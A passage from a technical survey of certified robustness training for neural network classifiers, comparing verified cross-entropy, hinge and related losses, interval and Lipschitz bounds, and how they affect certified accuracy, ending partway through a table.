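To prove this, let x′ be any input in the perturbation set. By the first condition, the loss at x′ depends only on the margins m_j(x′). Each m_j(x′) is at least the worst-case margin over j, which is at least v_j. Replacing the margins m_j(x′) with the verified margins v_j, one at a time, makes each margin smaller or leaves it unchanged, so by the second condition the loss cannot decrease. The loss at x′ is therefore at most the loss computed from the verified margins. This holds for every x′ in the set, including the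 one where the loss is largest.

Wong and Kolter (2017) proved this bound for their own verifier in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, but the argument works for any valid lower bounds on the margins. De Palma (2026) states the same two conditions. Cross-entropy and hinge loss satisfy both.

Some familiar losses don't meet both conditions. A penalty on the size of the logits breaks the first. The squared error between the softmax probabilities and the correct answer (1 for the true label, 0 for the rest) satisfies the first but breaks the second. Suppose the true label has a logit of 0, a rival label a has a logit of 10, and another rival b can have any logit from 0 to 10. When b's logit is 0, almost all the probability goes to a, and the squared errors add up to almost 2. When b's logit is 10, a and b split the probability almost evenly,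 and the total is about 1.5. The loss computed from both rivals' highest logits is therefore about 1.5, which is lower than the loss of almost 2 at an input the network could receive.

The verified cross-entropy can exceed the worst-case loss even when the verifier computes every margin exactly. The toy network's exact worst-case margins are 0.9 over a, 0.6 over b and 2.3 over c, and the cross-entropy computed from them is 0.72. But no single input has all three margins. The margin over a is smallest at (0.9, 0.9), and the margin over b is smallest at (0.9, 1.1). The largest loss at any single input is 0.70, at (0.9, 1.1).

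In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) write the worst-case cross-entropy over the inputs as equal to the cross-entropy computed from the exact worst-case margins. This is true with two labels but not in general with more. The hinge loss has no such gap because it uses only the smallest margin. The toy network's worst-case hinge loss is 0.4 whether we compute it from the exact worst-case margins or search the inputs for it. The cross-entropy gap is small compared with the effect of a loose verifier, which raised the toy network's cross-entropy from 0.72 to 1.26.

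### The link to certified accuracy

Certified accuracy also comes from a loss of this kind, the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Wong and Kolter note that it meets the first condition, and it also meets the second. When computed from verified margins, it is 1 for every input without a certificate, so its average over the test set is the fraction of inputs without certificates. The other two losses are upper bounds on it, up to a constant.

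If an input has no certificate, at least one v_j is zero or negative. Then exp(−v_j) is at least 1, and the verified cross-entropy is at least log(1 + 1) = ln 2, or about 0.693. The smallest margin is also at most zero, so the hinge loss with γ = 1 is at least 1. Neither loss is ever negative on certified inputs, so averaging over the test set gives

uncertified share ≤ average verified cross-entropy / ln 2

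uncertified share ≤ average verified hinge loss, with γ = 1.

For any other positive γ, we divide the average hinge loss by γ.

Models A and B from the previous section were each certified on three of four inputs. A's smallest verified margins were 2.0, 1.5, 1.2 and −0.1, and B's were 0.1, 0.05, 0.02 and −3.0. A's hinge losses are 0, 0, 0 and 1.1, which average 0.275. B's are 0.9, 0.95, 0.98 and 4.0, which average 1.708. If there is only one rival, so that the smallest margin is the only margin, the average verified cross-entropy is 0.334 for A and 1.261 for B. Both losses are higher for B, although the two models have the same certified accuracy.

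A low verified loss proves that certified accuracy is high, but certified accuracy can also be high when the loss is high. A's hinge loss shows that at most 27.5% of its inputs are uncertified, close to the true figure of 25%, while its cross-entropy gives an upper bound of 48%. B also has certificates for 75% of its inputs, but its losses give upper bounds of 171% and 182%, which are uninformative because the uncertified share can't exceed 100%.

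The verified cross-entropy of an individual input also doesn't always determine whether the input is certified. A loss below 0.693 means that it is. With K labels, a loss above log K means that it isn't, because at least one of the K − 1 exponentials must then exceed 1. A loss between these values can occur with either result. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, log K is 2.30, and for the four labels of the toy network it is 1.39. Both of the toy network's verified losses fall between the two thresholds, but the exact margins certify the input with a loss of 0.72, while the interval bounds fail to certify it with a loss of 1.26.

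### The first verified losses

The verified loss became a practical way to train deep networks in 2017 and 2018, and the early versions differed mainly in how they computed the margins. Wong and Kolter began with the region between straight lines that verifiers use in place of each ReLU. Minimising a margin over this region is a linear program, which solvers can solve exactly, but running a solver for every rival label of every training example would take far too long.

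Wong and Kolter used duality to avoid solving each linear program. Every linear program has a dual, a second problem in which any allowed solution, not only the best one, gives a lower bound on the answer to the first. They showed that the dual has almost the same structure as backpropagation, the backward pass that computes gradients in ordinary training. They set the dual's free variables by a simple formula, so that one backward pass gives a verified margin.

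If no ReLU changes state within the perturbation set, the calculation is very simple. The backward pass gives the gradient of the margin with respect to the inputs, and

verified margin = margin at the original input − ε × (sum of the sizes of the gradient's entries).

In the toy network, the margin over b is 2·x1 − 2·x2 + 1. Its gradient is (2, −2), whose absolute values sum to 4, so the verified margin is 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.6. The same rule gives 0.9 for a and 2.3 for c. These are the exact worst-case margins.

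If a ReLU's input lies between l and u and can be on either side of zero, the backward pass multiplies the signal through that unit by u/(u − l). If a larger output from the unit would reduce the margin, the verifier also subtracts a penalty equal to the height of the upper line at zero times the weight with which the unit's output lowers the margin. For an input range from −1 to 3, the multiplier and the height are both 0.75.

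The method also needs valid bounds l and u for every hidden unit. Wong and Kolter found them with the same dual calculation, starting at the first layer and working forward. They then put the verified margins into the cross-entropy loss and trained the network by gradient descent.

On MNIST at radius 0.1, their convolutional network had a test error of 1.80%, and 5.82% of test images had no certificate. PGD attacks caused errors on 4.11% of the images, so the true worst-case error was between 4.11% and 5.82%. An ordinary network had a lower test error, 1.07%, but PGD raised it to 81.68%, and the verifier certified none of its images. The only other guarantee they cite for MNIST left 35% of the images uncertified. It came from a method for two-layer networks that another team developed at about the same time.

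Training took about five hours on one graphics card, between a hundred and a thousand times as long as ordinary training. Most of this time went into finding the ranges of the hidden units, which required a separate pass for each input coordinate and for each ReLU that could change state. Wong and Kolter considered plain interval bounds as a faster alternative but rejected them because they were too loose. In one random network, a logit's true range was 1.81 to 1.85, but the interval bounds ran from −11.68 to 13.47, more than 600 times as wide.

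Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018), in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, computed bounds using abstract interpretation, a technique for proving properties of computer programs. The technique starts with a simple shape that contains the whole perturbation set and applies each of the network's operations to that shape instead of to a single input. The resulting shape contains every set of logits the network can produce for those inputs, so the largest loss in it is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The paper gives several ways to carry a shape through the network, some faster and others more precise. The shape can be a box, which gives interval bounds, or a zonotope, which also represents some of the ways units vary together.

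Gowal and colleagues also used boxes that year, but with a different loss from Mirman and colleagues. They set the true label's logit to its lower bound and every rival's logit to its upper bound, and called the result the worst-case logits. For the toy network these are 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 and 2.2. There may be no input that produces all of these values together, but cross-entropy is highest at this corner of the box, so its value there is an upper bound on the loss for every allowed input. They also merged the last layer with the subtraction that produces the margins, which makes the bounds tighter.

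### Weighting the clean and verified losses

Gowal and colleagues didn't train on the verified loss alone. Their objective was a weighted sum:

L = κ × (cross-entropy at the original input) + (1 − κ) × (verified cross-entropy).

The first term is often called the clean loss. Training began with κ = 1, which gives the bounds no weight, and slowly lowered κ to 1/2 while raising the radius from zero. When the radius is zero, the two losses are identical, so the objective is ordinary cross-entropy for any κ. Gowal and colleagues found that lowering κ gradually improved natural accuracy, but they considered the gradual increase in radius more important. They also found that training with a final radius larger than the test radius could help networks generalise.

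With κ = 1/2, the toy network's loss is halfway between 0.60 and 1.26, or 0.93. This weighted sum is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. With the exact worst-case margins, for example, the sum would be halfway between 0.60 and 0.72, or 0.66, which is below the worst-case loss of 0.70.

However, the weighted loss still limits the uncertified share. The clean loss can't be negative, so the verified part is at most L/(1 − κ), and

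uncertified share ≤ average L / ( (1 − κ)·ln 2 ).

At κ = 1/2, this bound is twice the average loss divided by ln 2. As κ approaches 1, the bound goes to infinity and the objective no longer guarantees any robustness.

On MNIST at radius 0.1, networks trained this way left 2.23% of the test images uncertified, compared with 3.67% for the best earlier result. At radius 0.3, the figure fell from 19.32% to 8.05%. Interval bounds that looked useless on a random network worked well on networks trained to suit them. The results showed that tight bounds during training were not essential, though they don't isolate the effect of the loss, because Gowal and colleagues also trained larger networks and checked them with a complete verifier.

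Kaulen and colleagues still use the verified loss in their 2026 comparison and credit the idea to Wong and Kolter. The best-known training methods now combine this loss with attacks in different ways.

### Certified soft accuracy

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so one very negative margin can dominate the average. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, use a bounded alternative called soft accuracy. This is the probability that softmax gives to the true label, averaged over the inputs. Evaluating softmax at the worst-case logits gives a certified lower bound on it. Written in terms of verified margins, the bound for one input is

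certified soft accuracy = 1 / ( 1 + Σ_j exp(−v_j) ),

or exp(−verified cross-entropy). The toy network gives the true label a probability of 0.55 at (1, 1). The interval bounds prove that this stays above 0.28 throughout the perturbation set, while the exact worst-case margins prove that it stays above 0.48.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues asked how far a network's weights could change, for instance through training on new data, before its accuracy on the original task might fall below a required level. Their intervals therefore cover the weights and leave the input fixed. The last step is the same, because interval bounds on the logits give worst-case logits whatever caused the logits to vary.

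The search for the largest box of weights that still met the accuracy requirement needed a gradient. Ordinary accuracy doesn't provide one, so the search used soft accuracy. The final certificate had to use ordinary accuracy because that was the property to be guaranteed. Certified training follows the same pattern when it uses cross-entropy to adjust the weights and certified accuracy to report the result.

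A bounded measure also makes it easier to draw conclusions about new data. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of N independent measurements is likely to be from the true average. For a quantity between 0 and 1, the limit at confidence 1 − β is √( ln(1/β) / (2N) ), which is 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 test inputs and 95% confidence. The inequality doesn't apply to unclipped cross-entropy, because a few rare inputs could have enormous losses.

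Certified soft accuracy can exceed certified accuracy, because an input without a certificate can still contribute up to 0.5. The only general guarantee is that certified accuracy is at least 2s − 1, where s is the certified soft accuracy. For models A and B, again with one rival per input, s is 0.735 and 0.397, so certified accuracy is at least 47% for A, but the bound for B is negative and guarantees nothing.

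### Using the loss to rank models

All three measures put A ahead of B. However, verified losses depend on the scale of the logits, which, as the previous section explained, has no effect on a network's answers or certificates. This dependence is a problem for reporting the losses alongside certified accuracy or ranking models by them.

If we multiply A's logits by 10, for example, its hinge loss rises from 0.275 to 0.5. The loss on the first three inputs was already zero and can't fall further, while the loss on the fourth, where A fails, rises from 1.1 to 2.0. The table shows this version of A, another with its logits multiplied by 60, and a model C whose smallest verified margin is 0.1 on each of the four inputs.

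| Model | Smallest verified margins | Certified accuracy | Hinge loss | Cross-entropy (one rival) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 1.5, 1.2, −0.1 | 75% | 0.275 | 0.334 |
| A, logits × 10 | 20, 15, 12, −1 | 75% | 0.500 | 0.328 |
| A, logits × 60 | 120, 90, 72, −6 | 75% | 1.750 | 1.501 |
| B | 0.1, 0.05, 0.02, −3.0 | 75% | 1.708 | 1.261 |
| C | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 100% | 0.900 | 0.644 |

Scaling A by 10 makes it look much worse under the hinge loss and slightly better under cross-entropy. Scaling it by 60 makes it look worse than B under both. Model C has a certificate for every input, but it does worse under both losses than the original A, which has certificates for only three inputs.

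Scale is much less of a problem in training. The upper limits on the uncertified share hold at any scale, and gradient descent adjusts the last layer along with the rest of the network, so it can find a scale that suits the loss. The choice between cross-entropy and hinge loss affects how the network trains, but a training loss only has to lead to a good network, not give comparable numbers for two networks trained separately.

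Comparing two verifiers on the same network is also safe, because the scale is the same for both. If one verifier gives a lower verified loss on an input, at least one of its margins is tighter. Maleki and Adibi note that researchers rarely compare verifiers this way, because the result shows only which bound is tighter, not how many inputs are robust.

Comparisons between trained networks are harder to interpret. De Palma, Durand and colleagues compared the verified loss from interval bounds across CIFAR-10 networks trained against different attacks. Networks trained against attacks with more steps had lower loss. As the training radius grew, the loss fell for networks trained against PGD with five or ten steps and rose for those trained against a one-step attack. They attribute the lower losses to the networks behaving more like linear functions near each input, which would make interval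 bounds tighter.

That may well be right, but smaller logits could have the same effect. When the verified margins are far below zero, as they usually are for networks trained only on attacks, cross-entropy is nearly proportional to the scale of the logits. A margin of −30 gives a loss of 30.0, and dividing the logits by 10 lowers it to 3.05 without bringing the input any closer to being certified. We would need to know the size of the logits too to tell the two explanations apart.

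### Normalising the logits

We could fix this by putting the models on a common scale before comparing them, for example by multiplying each model's logits by the positive constant that gives the lowest average loss. For the hinge loss, A's best constant is 0.83, which gives a loss of 0.271. C's loss falls to zero once we multiply its logits by 10. B's loss only approaches its lowest value of 1 as the constant shrinks towards zero, because any positive constant raises the loss on the fourth input by more than it lowers the total on the other three. From lowest loss to highest, the order is now C, A, B, and rescaling a model's last layer can't change it.

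This still doesn't make the ranking agree with certified accuracy. A model D with margins of 2, 2, −0.01 and −0.01 has a certified accuracy of only 50%, but its hinge loss at its best scale is 0.503, about half of B's, because two slight failures add less to the loss than one severe failure. Someone might prefer D for that reason if they expected a better verifier to certify the last two inputs, but then the loss isn't measuring how many inputs are certified.

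A single constant also can't correct for a scale that varies between inputs. Multiplying all the logits by a positive factor never changes which one is largest, even if the factor is different for each input. Suppose B's logits were 100 times as large throughout the perturbation sets of the first three inputs and one-thirtieth as large throughout the fourth. If the verified margins scaled in the same way, they would be 10, 5, 2 and −0.1. The hinge loss would then be 0.275, the same as A's, although B's predictions would be unchanged at every point in all four sets.

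We can cancel such a factor by dividing each verified margin by the margin at the original input, provided the network classifies that input correctly. The result is the proportion of the margin that remains under the worst perturbation. In the toy network, the worst-case margin over b falls from 1 to 0.6, leaving 60%. As long as the ReLUs don't change state, this margin falls linearly with the radius and reaches zero at 0.25, so the proportion left at radius 0.1 is 1 − 0.1/0.25. In this case, normalising each input's margin separately gives the same information as the radius at which that margin reaches zero.

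### Radii in input space

It is simpler to report the largest radius at which a verifier can prove that a network's answer on an image stays the same, as Wong and Kolter did in 2017. Their bound can only get worse as the radius grows, so a standard root-finding method found this radius in five or six steps per image. For correctly classified MNIST digits, it was about 0.007 with ordinary training and about 0.1, the radius used in training, with certified training. The ordinary network's certified accuracy at a radius of 0.1 was zero, and the radii also show how far it was from having any certificates at that level.

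A radius is in the units of the input, such as pixel values, so rescaling the logits can't change it. When we bound the toy network's logits separately, the verified margin over b is 1 − 12·ε, which reaches zero at a radius of 0.083. Multiplying the logits by 10 turns the margin into 10 − 120·ε, which reaches zero at the same radius. But the certified radius does depend on the verifier, and here it is less than the true radius, since the true label has the highest logit until 0.25.

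Using radii therefore resolves the objection about scale, but a high average can hide failures on hard inputs, as the previous section showed. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) tested how serious this is by discarding hard training examples, giving more weight to some of the rest and optimising heavily for the easy ones. They reached the best average certified radius reported on CIFAR-10 without training for robustness on the full range of data. They also found that existing training methods had raised the average while making networks less robust on hard inputs.

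Sun and colleagues recommend reporting a whole distribution instead of an average. For smoothed classifiers, they suggest the distribution of the underlying network's accuracy on noisy copies of each input. For the verifiers discussed here, the natural equivalent is the distribution of certified radii, which contains the same information as the curve of certified accuracy against radius. On that curve, an unusually large radius on one input can't offset a missing certificate on another.

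## How cross-entropy and hinge losses train differently

With one rival label and a margin m, cross-entropy is log(1 + exp(−m)) and hinge loss is max(0, γ − m). Gradient descent changes a network's weights in proportion to the slope of the loss, so the size of the slope tells us how hard training pushes the margin upwards:

cross-entropy push = 1 / (1 + exp(m))

hinge push = 1 if m < γ, and 0 if m > γ.

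A third loss, clipped hinge, is min( γ, max(0, γ − m) ). It stops rising once the margin is negative, so its push is 1 for margins between 0 and γ and zero everywhere else. With γ = 1, the three compare like this:

| Margin | Cross-entropy push | Hinge push | Clipped hinge push |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.52 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
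| 5 | 0.007 | 0 | 0 |

Cross-entropy's gradient with respect to the margin is largest for the inputs with the lowest margins, but it never reaches zero, so small gradients from many inputs can add up. A thousand inputs with a margin of 5 together contribute about as much as seven badly misclassified ones. Hinge loss has the same size gradient for every input below the target margin, no matter how far below, and zero gradient for the rest. Clipped hinge loss has a nonzero gradient only for inputs that the network classifies correctly but with a margin below the target.

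The same formulas apply to verified margins. Model A had margins of 2.0, 1.5, 1.2 and −0.1. Cross-entropy puts half of its push on the three inputs that already have certificates, while hinge loss puts all of its push on the fourth. For model B, with margins of 0.1, 0.05, 0.02 and −3.0, hinge loss pushes equally on all four inputs, and cross-entropy pushes about twice as hard on the last as on each of the others.

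When there are several rival classes, cross-entropy pushes against each in proportion to its softmax probability. In the toy network, interval bounds gave verified margins of −0.1 over a, −0.2 over b and 1.7 over c, so the pushes are 0.31, 0.35 and 0.05. Hinge loss pushes only against b, which has the lowest margin, although the margin over a is almost as low.

### Confidence at the worst perturbation

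Cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin grows, so computing it from verified margins trains the network to be ever more confident at the worst perturbation. A loss of 0.05 requires a verified margin of about 3, which corresponds to a softmax probability of 95%. If perturbations can reduce the margin by 2, the network needs a margin of 5, or a probability of 99.3%, at the original input. A network that has to be this confident may fail to fit images that are ambiguous or close to images of another class. A hinge loss stops rewarding larger margins once they reach its target, which leaves the network more room to fit the unperturbed data.

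Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019) raised this objection in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, citing earlier work on overconfident models, and tried both losses. Their task was to classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, when an attacker can delete some of the links. The network computes logits for each node from that node's features, then averages them over the graph with weights from PageRank, which measures how often a random walk along the links visits each node. If the attacker is limited only in the number of changes per node, an efficient algorithm finds the exact worst-case margins, so a loose bound can't distort the comparison of losses.

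One of their losses was the verified cross-entropy. The other, which they call robust hinge loss, was

cross-entropy on the original graph + Σ_j max( 0, M − worst-case margin over j ).

Once every worst-case margin reaches M, only ordinary cross-entropy is left in the loss. On Citeseer, a citation graph with 3,312 nodes in six classes, ordinary training gave an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall) of 0.70, compared with 0.72 for robust cross-entropy and 0.73 for robust hinge. The robust losses also raised the share of nodes with certificates by about 13% at the attack strength used in training, and robust cross-entropy certified more nodes than robust hinge.

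We would expect that ordering if the objection were right, but it is weak evidence. A difference of 0.01 is small for networks trained on 120 labelled nodes, and robust cross-entropy still outperformed ordinary training on the original graph. The hinge version also included an ordinary cross-entropy term that robust cross-entropy lacked, so we can't tell whether the shape of the loss or the extra term made the difference. Bojchevski and Günnemann certified each node's predicted label, so their count includes wrong predictions that no allowed attack changes.

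### Verified margins from a Lipschitz bound

Several later experiments on the shape of the loss used networks whose verified margins are much simpler to compute. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the distance its input moves. If L_j is such a limit for the margin over rival j, the margin can fall by at most ε·L_j within radius ε, so

verified margin over j = m_j(x) − ε·L_j.

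In the toy network L_b is 4, so the verified margin over b at radius 0.1 is 0.6, the same as with Wong and Kolter's gradient rule. But the Lipschitz limit holds at every input, so we only need to compute it once for the whole test set, which makes certification fast. Hu, Zou and colleagues certified all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, in less than a minute (*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, 2023).

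A deep network's Lipschitz bound is usually the product of its layers' bounds. Brau and colleagues point out that for an ordinarily trained network this product is typically far too pessimistic, so the certified radii are tiny. Researchers therefore either build every layer with a bound of 1 or penalise the product during training.

Even if every layer has a limit of 1, the margin can change faster than that. When each coordinate may move by ε, the true label's logit may fall by ε while a rival's rises by ε, so L_j is 2. Many of these networks instead use the perturbation's Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which makes L_j √2. Radii in the two measures aren't comparable. For example, a change of 2/255 in all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of about 111/255.

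The bound is loose wherever the network changes more slowly than its limit allows. Brau and colleagues describe classifiers that avoid this with a slope of exactly 1, so that with two labels the score equals the distance to the decision boundary. They also stress that a better estimate of L doesn't enlarge the certificates enough by itself, because training has to push the boundary away from the data, which it does through the loss. If L_j is fixed, the network can't inflate its margins by multiplying its logits, so the objection about scale no longer applies, and a verified loss is an ordinary loss with the margins shifted by a constant. For coordinatewise perturbations, a hinge target of γ on the verified margin is the same as a target of γ + 2ε on the original one.

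### Why plain hinge loss failed on distance networks

*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed account of problems with hinge loss. Each unit in the network outputs the largest difference between any coordinate of its input and the matching weight, plus a constant. Changing every input coordinate by at most ε therefore changes each output by at most ε, so an image is certified when its margin is greater than 2ε.

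Zhang and colleagues proved that a network of this kind can certify every training image if images from different classes are far enough apart, which is true of CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. Yet earlier training with hinge loss had reached a certified accuracy of only 33.30% on the test images. The target margin was 80/255, which just 1.62% of the training images reached, and fewer than 2.5% did even after 4,000 passes through the data. For the other images, hinge loss is linear in the margin, so training simply maximised the average margin, and neither the target nor ε affected the gradient.

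The cause was a smoother distance used to make training possible. The largest difference depends on a single coordinate, which leaves almost all the weights with no gradient. Training therefore began with the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the differences, which approaches the largest difference as p grows. Over the course of training, p rose from 8 to 1,000.

With a small p, however, the units exceed the Lipschitz limit of 1. For this six-layer network, the limit at p = 8 was about 568, and attacks changed the logits by more than 100 times the change in the input on average. Large margins were therefore easy to get and were weak evidence of robustness. With a low hinge target, the network would reach the target early and the loss would stop increasing the margins. When p rose, the margins collapsed, and by then the gradients were too sparse to recover them. The high target kept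 hinge loss increasing the margins in the early phase, but the network could not reach that target later.

Cross-entropy has no target, so it keeps pushing at any scale. Zhang and colleagues used it for the early phase and clipped hinge for the late one:

loss = λ × cross-entropy( s × logits ) + min( 1, max( 0, 1 − m/θ ) ).

Here m is the margin over the highest-scoring wrong class at the original input, θ is the target, and s is a scale that the network learns. The weight λ shrinks towards zero as p grows. Clipping removes the margin term's gradient on misclassified images. The cross-entropy term already handles these images, and they have little chance of becoming robust late in training. Clipping also makes the loss track the number of uncertified images more closely, because a very negative margin adds no more to the loss than a slightly negative one.

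They then compared five losses on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with the same architecture, tuning the settings for each loss separately:

| Loss | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 56.80% | 33.30% |
| Cross-entropy | 55.58% | 33.23% |
| Cross-entropy, true logit lowered by θ | 53.37% | 34.91% |
| Cross-entropy + clipped hinge, fixed λ | 53.51% | 39.24% |
| Cross-entropy + clipped hinge, shrinking λ | 54.30% | 40.06% |

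The combined loss certified 6.8 points more than hinge loss. Little of that gain came from training longer, because a run with the older number of passes still reached 39.61%. This is good evidence that the choice of loss made a difference. Neither component of the combined loss works well alone. With λ = 0 from the start, clipped hinge scored 10%, the same as guessing, because nothing pushed the misclassified images towards the right label.

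The mixture also controls the trade-off between natural and certified accuracy. With λ fixed at 0.1, the network had 58.99% natural accuracy and 37.67% certified accuracy. Reducing λ to 0.02 lowered natural accuracy by 5.5 points and raised certified accuracy by 1.6 points. At 0.005, both were worse, and the results varied widely between runs.

The best target margin was 48/255, although a certificate needs only just over 16/255. With a target of 24/255, certified accuracy was only 35.23%. On the training images the best target was close to 16/255, so the extra margin seems to matter because margins shrink on new images.

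These networks do well at large radii. Their score of 40.06% beats all six scores from interval-based methods in the 2025 comparison, the highest of which was 35.41% at the same radius. With hinge loss, the same architecture would have ranked near the bottom of that list. But at radius 2/255, even the new loss gave only 54.12%, about ten points below the best of those methods.

### A bonus for larger certificates

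Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, had the opposite complaint about cross-entropy, which was that its push fades too soon. Once the loss is small, training barely raises the margin, even if the network could manage a larger one. They worked with convolutional networks whose Lipschitz limit is 1 for Euclidean distance, so the certified radius of a correctly classified image is m/√2, with m again the margin over the strongest rival. Their loss subtracts a multiple of that radius:

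loss = cross-entropy − w × max( 0, m/√2 ).

Unlike hinge loss, this bonus has no target margin, so it keeps increasing as margins grow. In a network without a Lipschitz limit, training could increase it just by scaling up the logits. Singla and colleagues first tried the bonus without the maximum, but it put too much weight on misclassified images, and the certificates for correctly classified ones stayed small. With the maximum, misclassified images don't affect the bonus, just as they don't affect clipped hinge loss.

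The paper's main results combine the bonus with a new activation function, which replaces ReLU between layers. For a 15-layer network on CIFAR-10, the paper reports that the two changes together raise certified accuracy at Euclidean radius 108/255 by 5.81 points and lower natural accuracy by 0.29 points. Its detailed results add the changes one at a time. The activation accounts for 1.44 points of the certified gain and the bonus for 4.37. The bonus lowered natural accuracy by 1.02 points, but the activation had already raised it enough to offset most of that loss.

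At all eight network depths, the bonus raised certified accuracy by 4.3 to 5.1 points at radius 108/255 but by at most 1.1 points at 36/255, and it lowered natural accuracy by 0.6 to 1.2 points. This fits how the bonus works, because it mostly enlarges margins that are already positive, which adds certificates only at larger radii.

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the bonus mattered less, adding between 0.7 and 1.7 points at 108/255. For the 15-layer network at 36/255, changing the last layer raised certified accuracy by 4.71 points, while the bonus added 0.57. The change let the weight vectors of different labels point in any direction, whereas earlier networks kept them at right angles. The certificate then divides each margin by the length of the difference between the two labels' weight vectors, and this length replaces √2 as the limit L_j.

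### Pushing against several rivals at once

Hu and colleagues found a different weakness, which appears on datasets with many classes. The loss they started from lowers the score of only the wrong class closest to overtaking the true label. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, that class changed from one pass through the data to the next for more than 30% of the training images during the first 100 passes, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10. After each change, training works on lowering the new class's score, and the previous one's can rise again.

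Their replacement, Efficient Margin Maximization (EMMA), includes every rival, as verified cross-entropy does, but adapts the radius to each of them. It takes the largest radius at which the current network keeps the true label ahead of that rival, and limits it to the range from 0 to ε. If r_j is the result, then

EMMA loss = log( 1 + Σ_j exp( −(m_j − r_j·L_j) ) ).

If a rival label is ahead of the true label, r_j is zero and the loss treats that rival as ordinary cross-entropy would. If the true label is ahead but not by enough for a certificate at ε, r_j·L_j cancels the margin, and with one rival the push is always 1/2. If the true label is ahead by enough for a certificate, the loss uses the verified margin, and the push fades as that margin grows.

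EMMA pushes less on misclassified inputs than verified cross-entropy does. Suppose the margin is −1 and perturbations can lower it by 2. The verified margin is then −3, so verified cross-entropy gives a push of 0.95, while EMMA gives 0.73. Training with EMMA can therefore focus on classifying an input correctly before making that classification robust. Gradient descent treats r_j as a constant, because otherwise the rival's logit would cancel out of the middle case and get no gradient. But the limits L_j aren't fixed in these networks, so training can also raise a verified margin by lowering L_j.

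Hu and colleagues compared the loss with TRADES, a variant of the earlier loss that balances natural accuracy against robustness. They used an ordinary convolutional network and LiResNet, a new architecture that adds each layer's input to its output while keeping the Lipschitz bound tight. The table gives certified accuracy at Euclidean radius 36/255.

| Dataset | Classes | Convolutional, TRADES | Convolutional, EMMA | LiResNet, TRADES | LiResNet, EMMA |
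|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 58.8% | 59.2% | 66.2% | 66.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 34.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% | 37.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 26.6% | 27.4% | 28.8% | 30.3% |

EMMA helped in all six comparisons, by between 0.1 and 1.5 points. The gains on CIFAR-10 are small enough to be due to chance. The gains on the larger datasets are more convincing and fit the explanation about changing rivals, though the convolutional network gained slightly less with 200 classes than with 100.

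Most of the paper's 70.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes from changes other than the loss. With EMMA and 12 blocks of layers, switching from the convolutional network to LiResNet raised certified accuracy by 7.1 points, but deep convolutional networks trained badly, and with six blocks the difference was only 1.5 points. Adding training images from a generative model raised the largest network from 66.9% to 70.1%, more than twice EMMA's biggest gain on any dataset. The same approach reached 35.0% certified accuracy on ImageNet, which Hu and colleagues believe was the first result there with a guarantee that didn't rely on random sampling.

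### Margins as a limited resource

In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) found two faults in the bonus from 2021. Its gradient jumps when an input goes from misclassified to correctly classified, and the bonus can dominate the rest of the loss. With a weight of 0.1, the bonus adds a gradient of size 0.07 as soon as the margin becomes positive, and it stays at 0.07 for every larger margin. At a margin of 5, this is ten times the cross-entropy gradient of 0.007, so training keeps increasing the margins of inputs that are already easy.

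This can do harm because a Lipschitz network's margins are limited. Suppose two images have different labels, and the network classifies each with a margin of at least M over the other's label. The difference between those two logits must then change by at least 2M from one image to the other. It can change by at most √2 per unit of Euclidean distance, so the images must be at least √2·M apart. Where images of different classes are close together, a larger margin for one leaves less for the other, and a loss that always rewards larger margins can increase the margins of some images by reducing those of others.

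Lai and colleagues make a more general argument with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can fit random labels. They show that a family with low complexity can't reduce the average margin loss on the training data below a certain level, and that this level rises as the complexity falls. They therefore designed their logit annealing loss to increase the margins of most data points.

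They report better certified accuracy than earlier methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet. Their network also has a new type of layer, which preserves the length of its input exactly and takes less time and memory to train than earlier comparable layers. The reported accuracies therefore reflect both the architecture and the loss, as do the best scores from 2021 and 2023.

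## How interval bounds compare the true label with its rivals

Interval bounds can make the verified cross-entropy too high in three ways. The verifier may subtract one logit interval from another, it bounds each hidden unit separately, and the loss may combine margins that reach their minimums at different inputs. In the toy network, subtracting logit intervals causes about 95% of the error and is the easiest to fix.

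### Subtracting before or after bounding

In the toy network, subtracting each rival's upper logit bound from y's lower bound gave verified margins of −0.1 over a, −0.2 over b and 1.7 over c. But the two bounds in a subtraction can require different values of the same hidden unit. The logit of y reaches its lower bound of 3.9 when h1 is 1.8 and h2 is 0.3, while the logit of a reaches its upper bound of 4.0 when h1 is 2.2 and h2 is 0.7.

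We can avoid this contradiction by subtracting the weights first. The margin over a is (2 − 1.5)·h1 + (1 − 1)·h2, or 0.5·h1. Since h1 is at least 1.8, the margin is at least 0.9. This is the merged last layer, and it gives higher margins for all three rivals:

| Rival | Margin | Separate logit intervals | Merged last layer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
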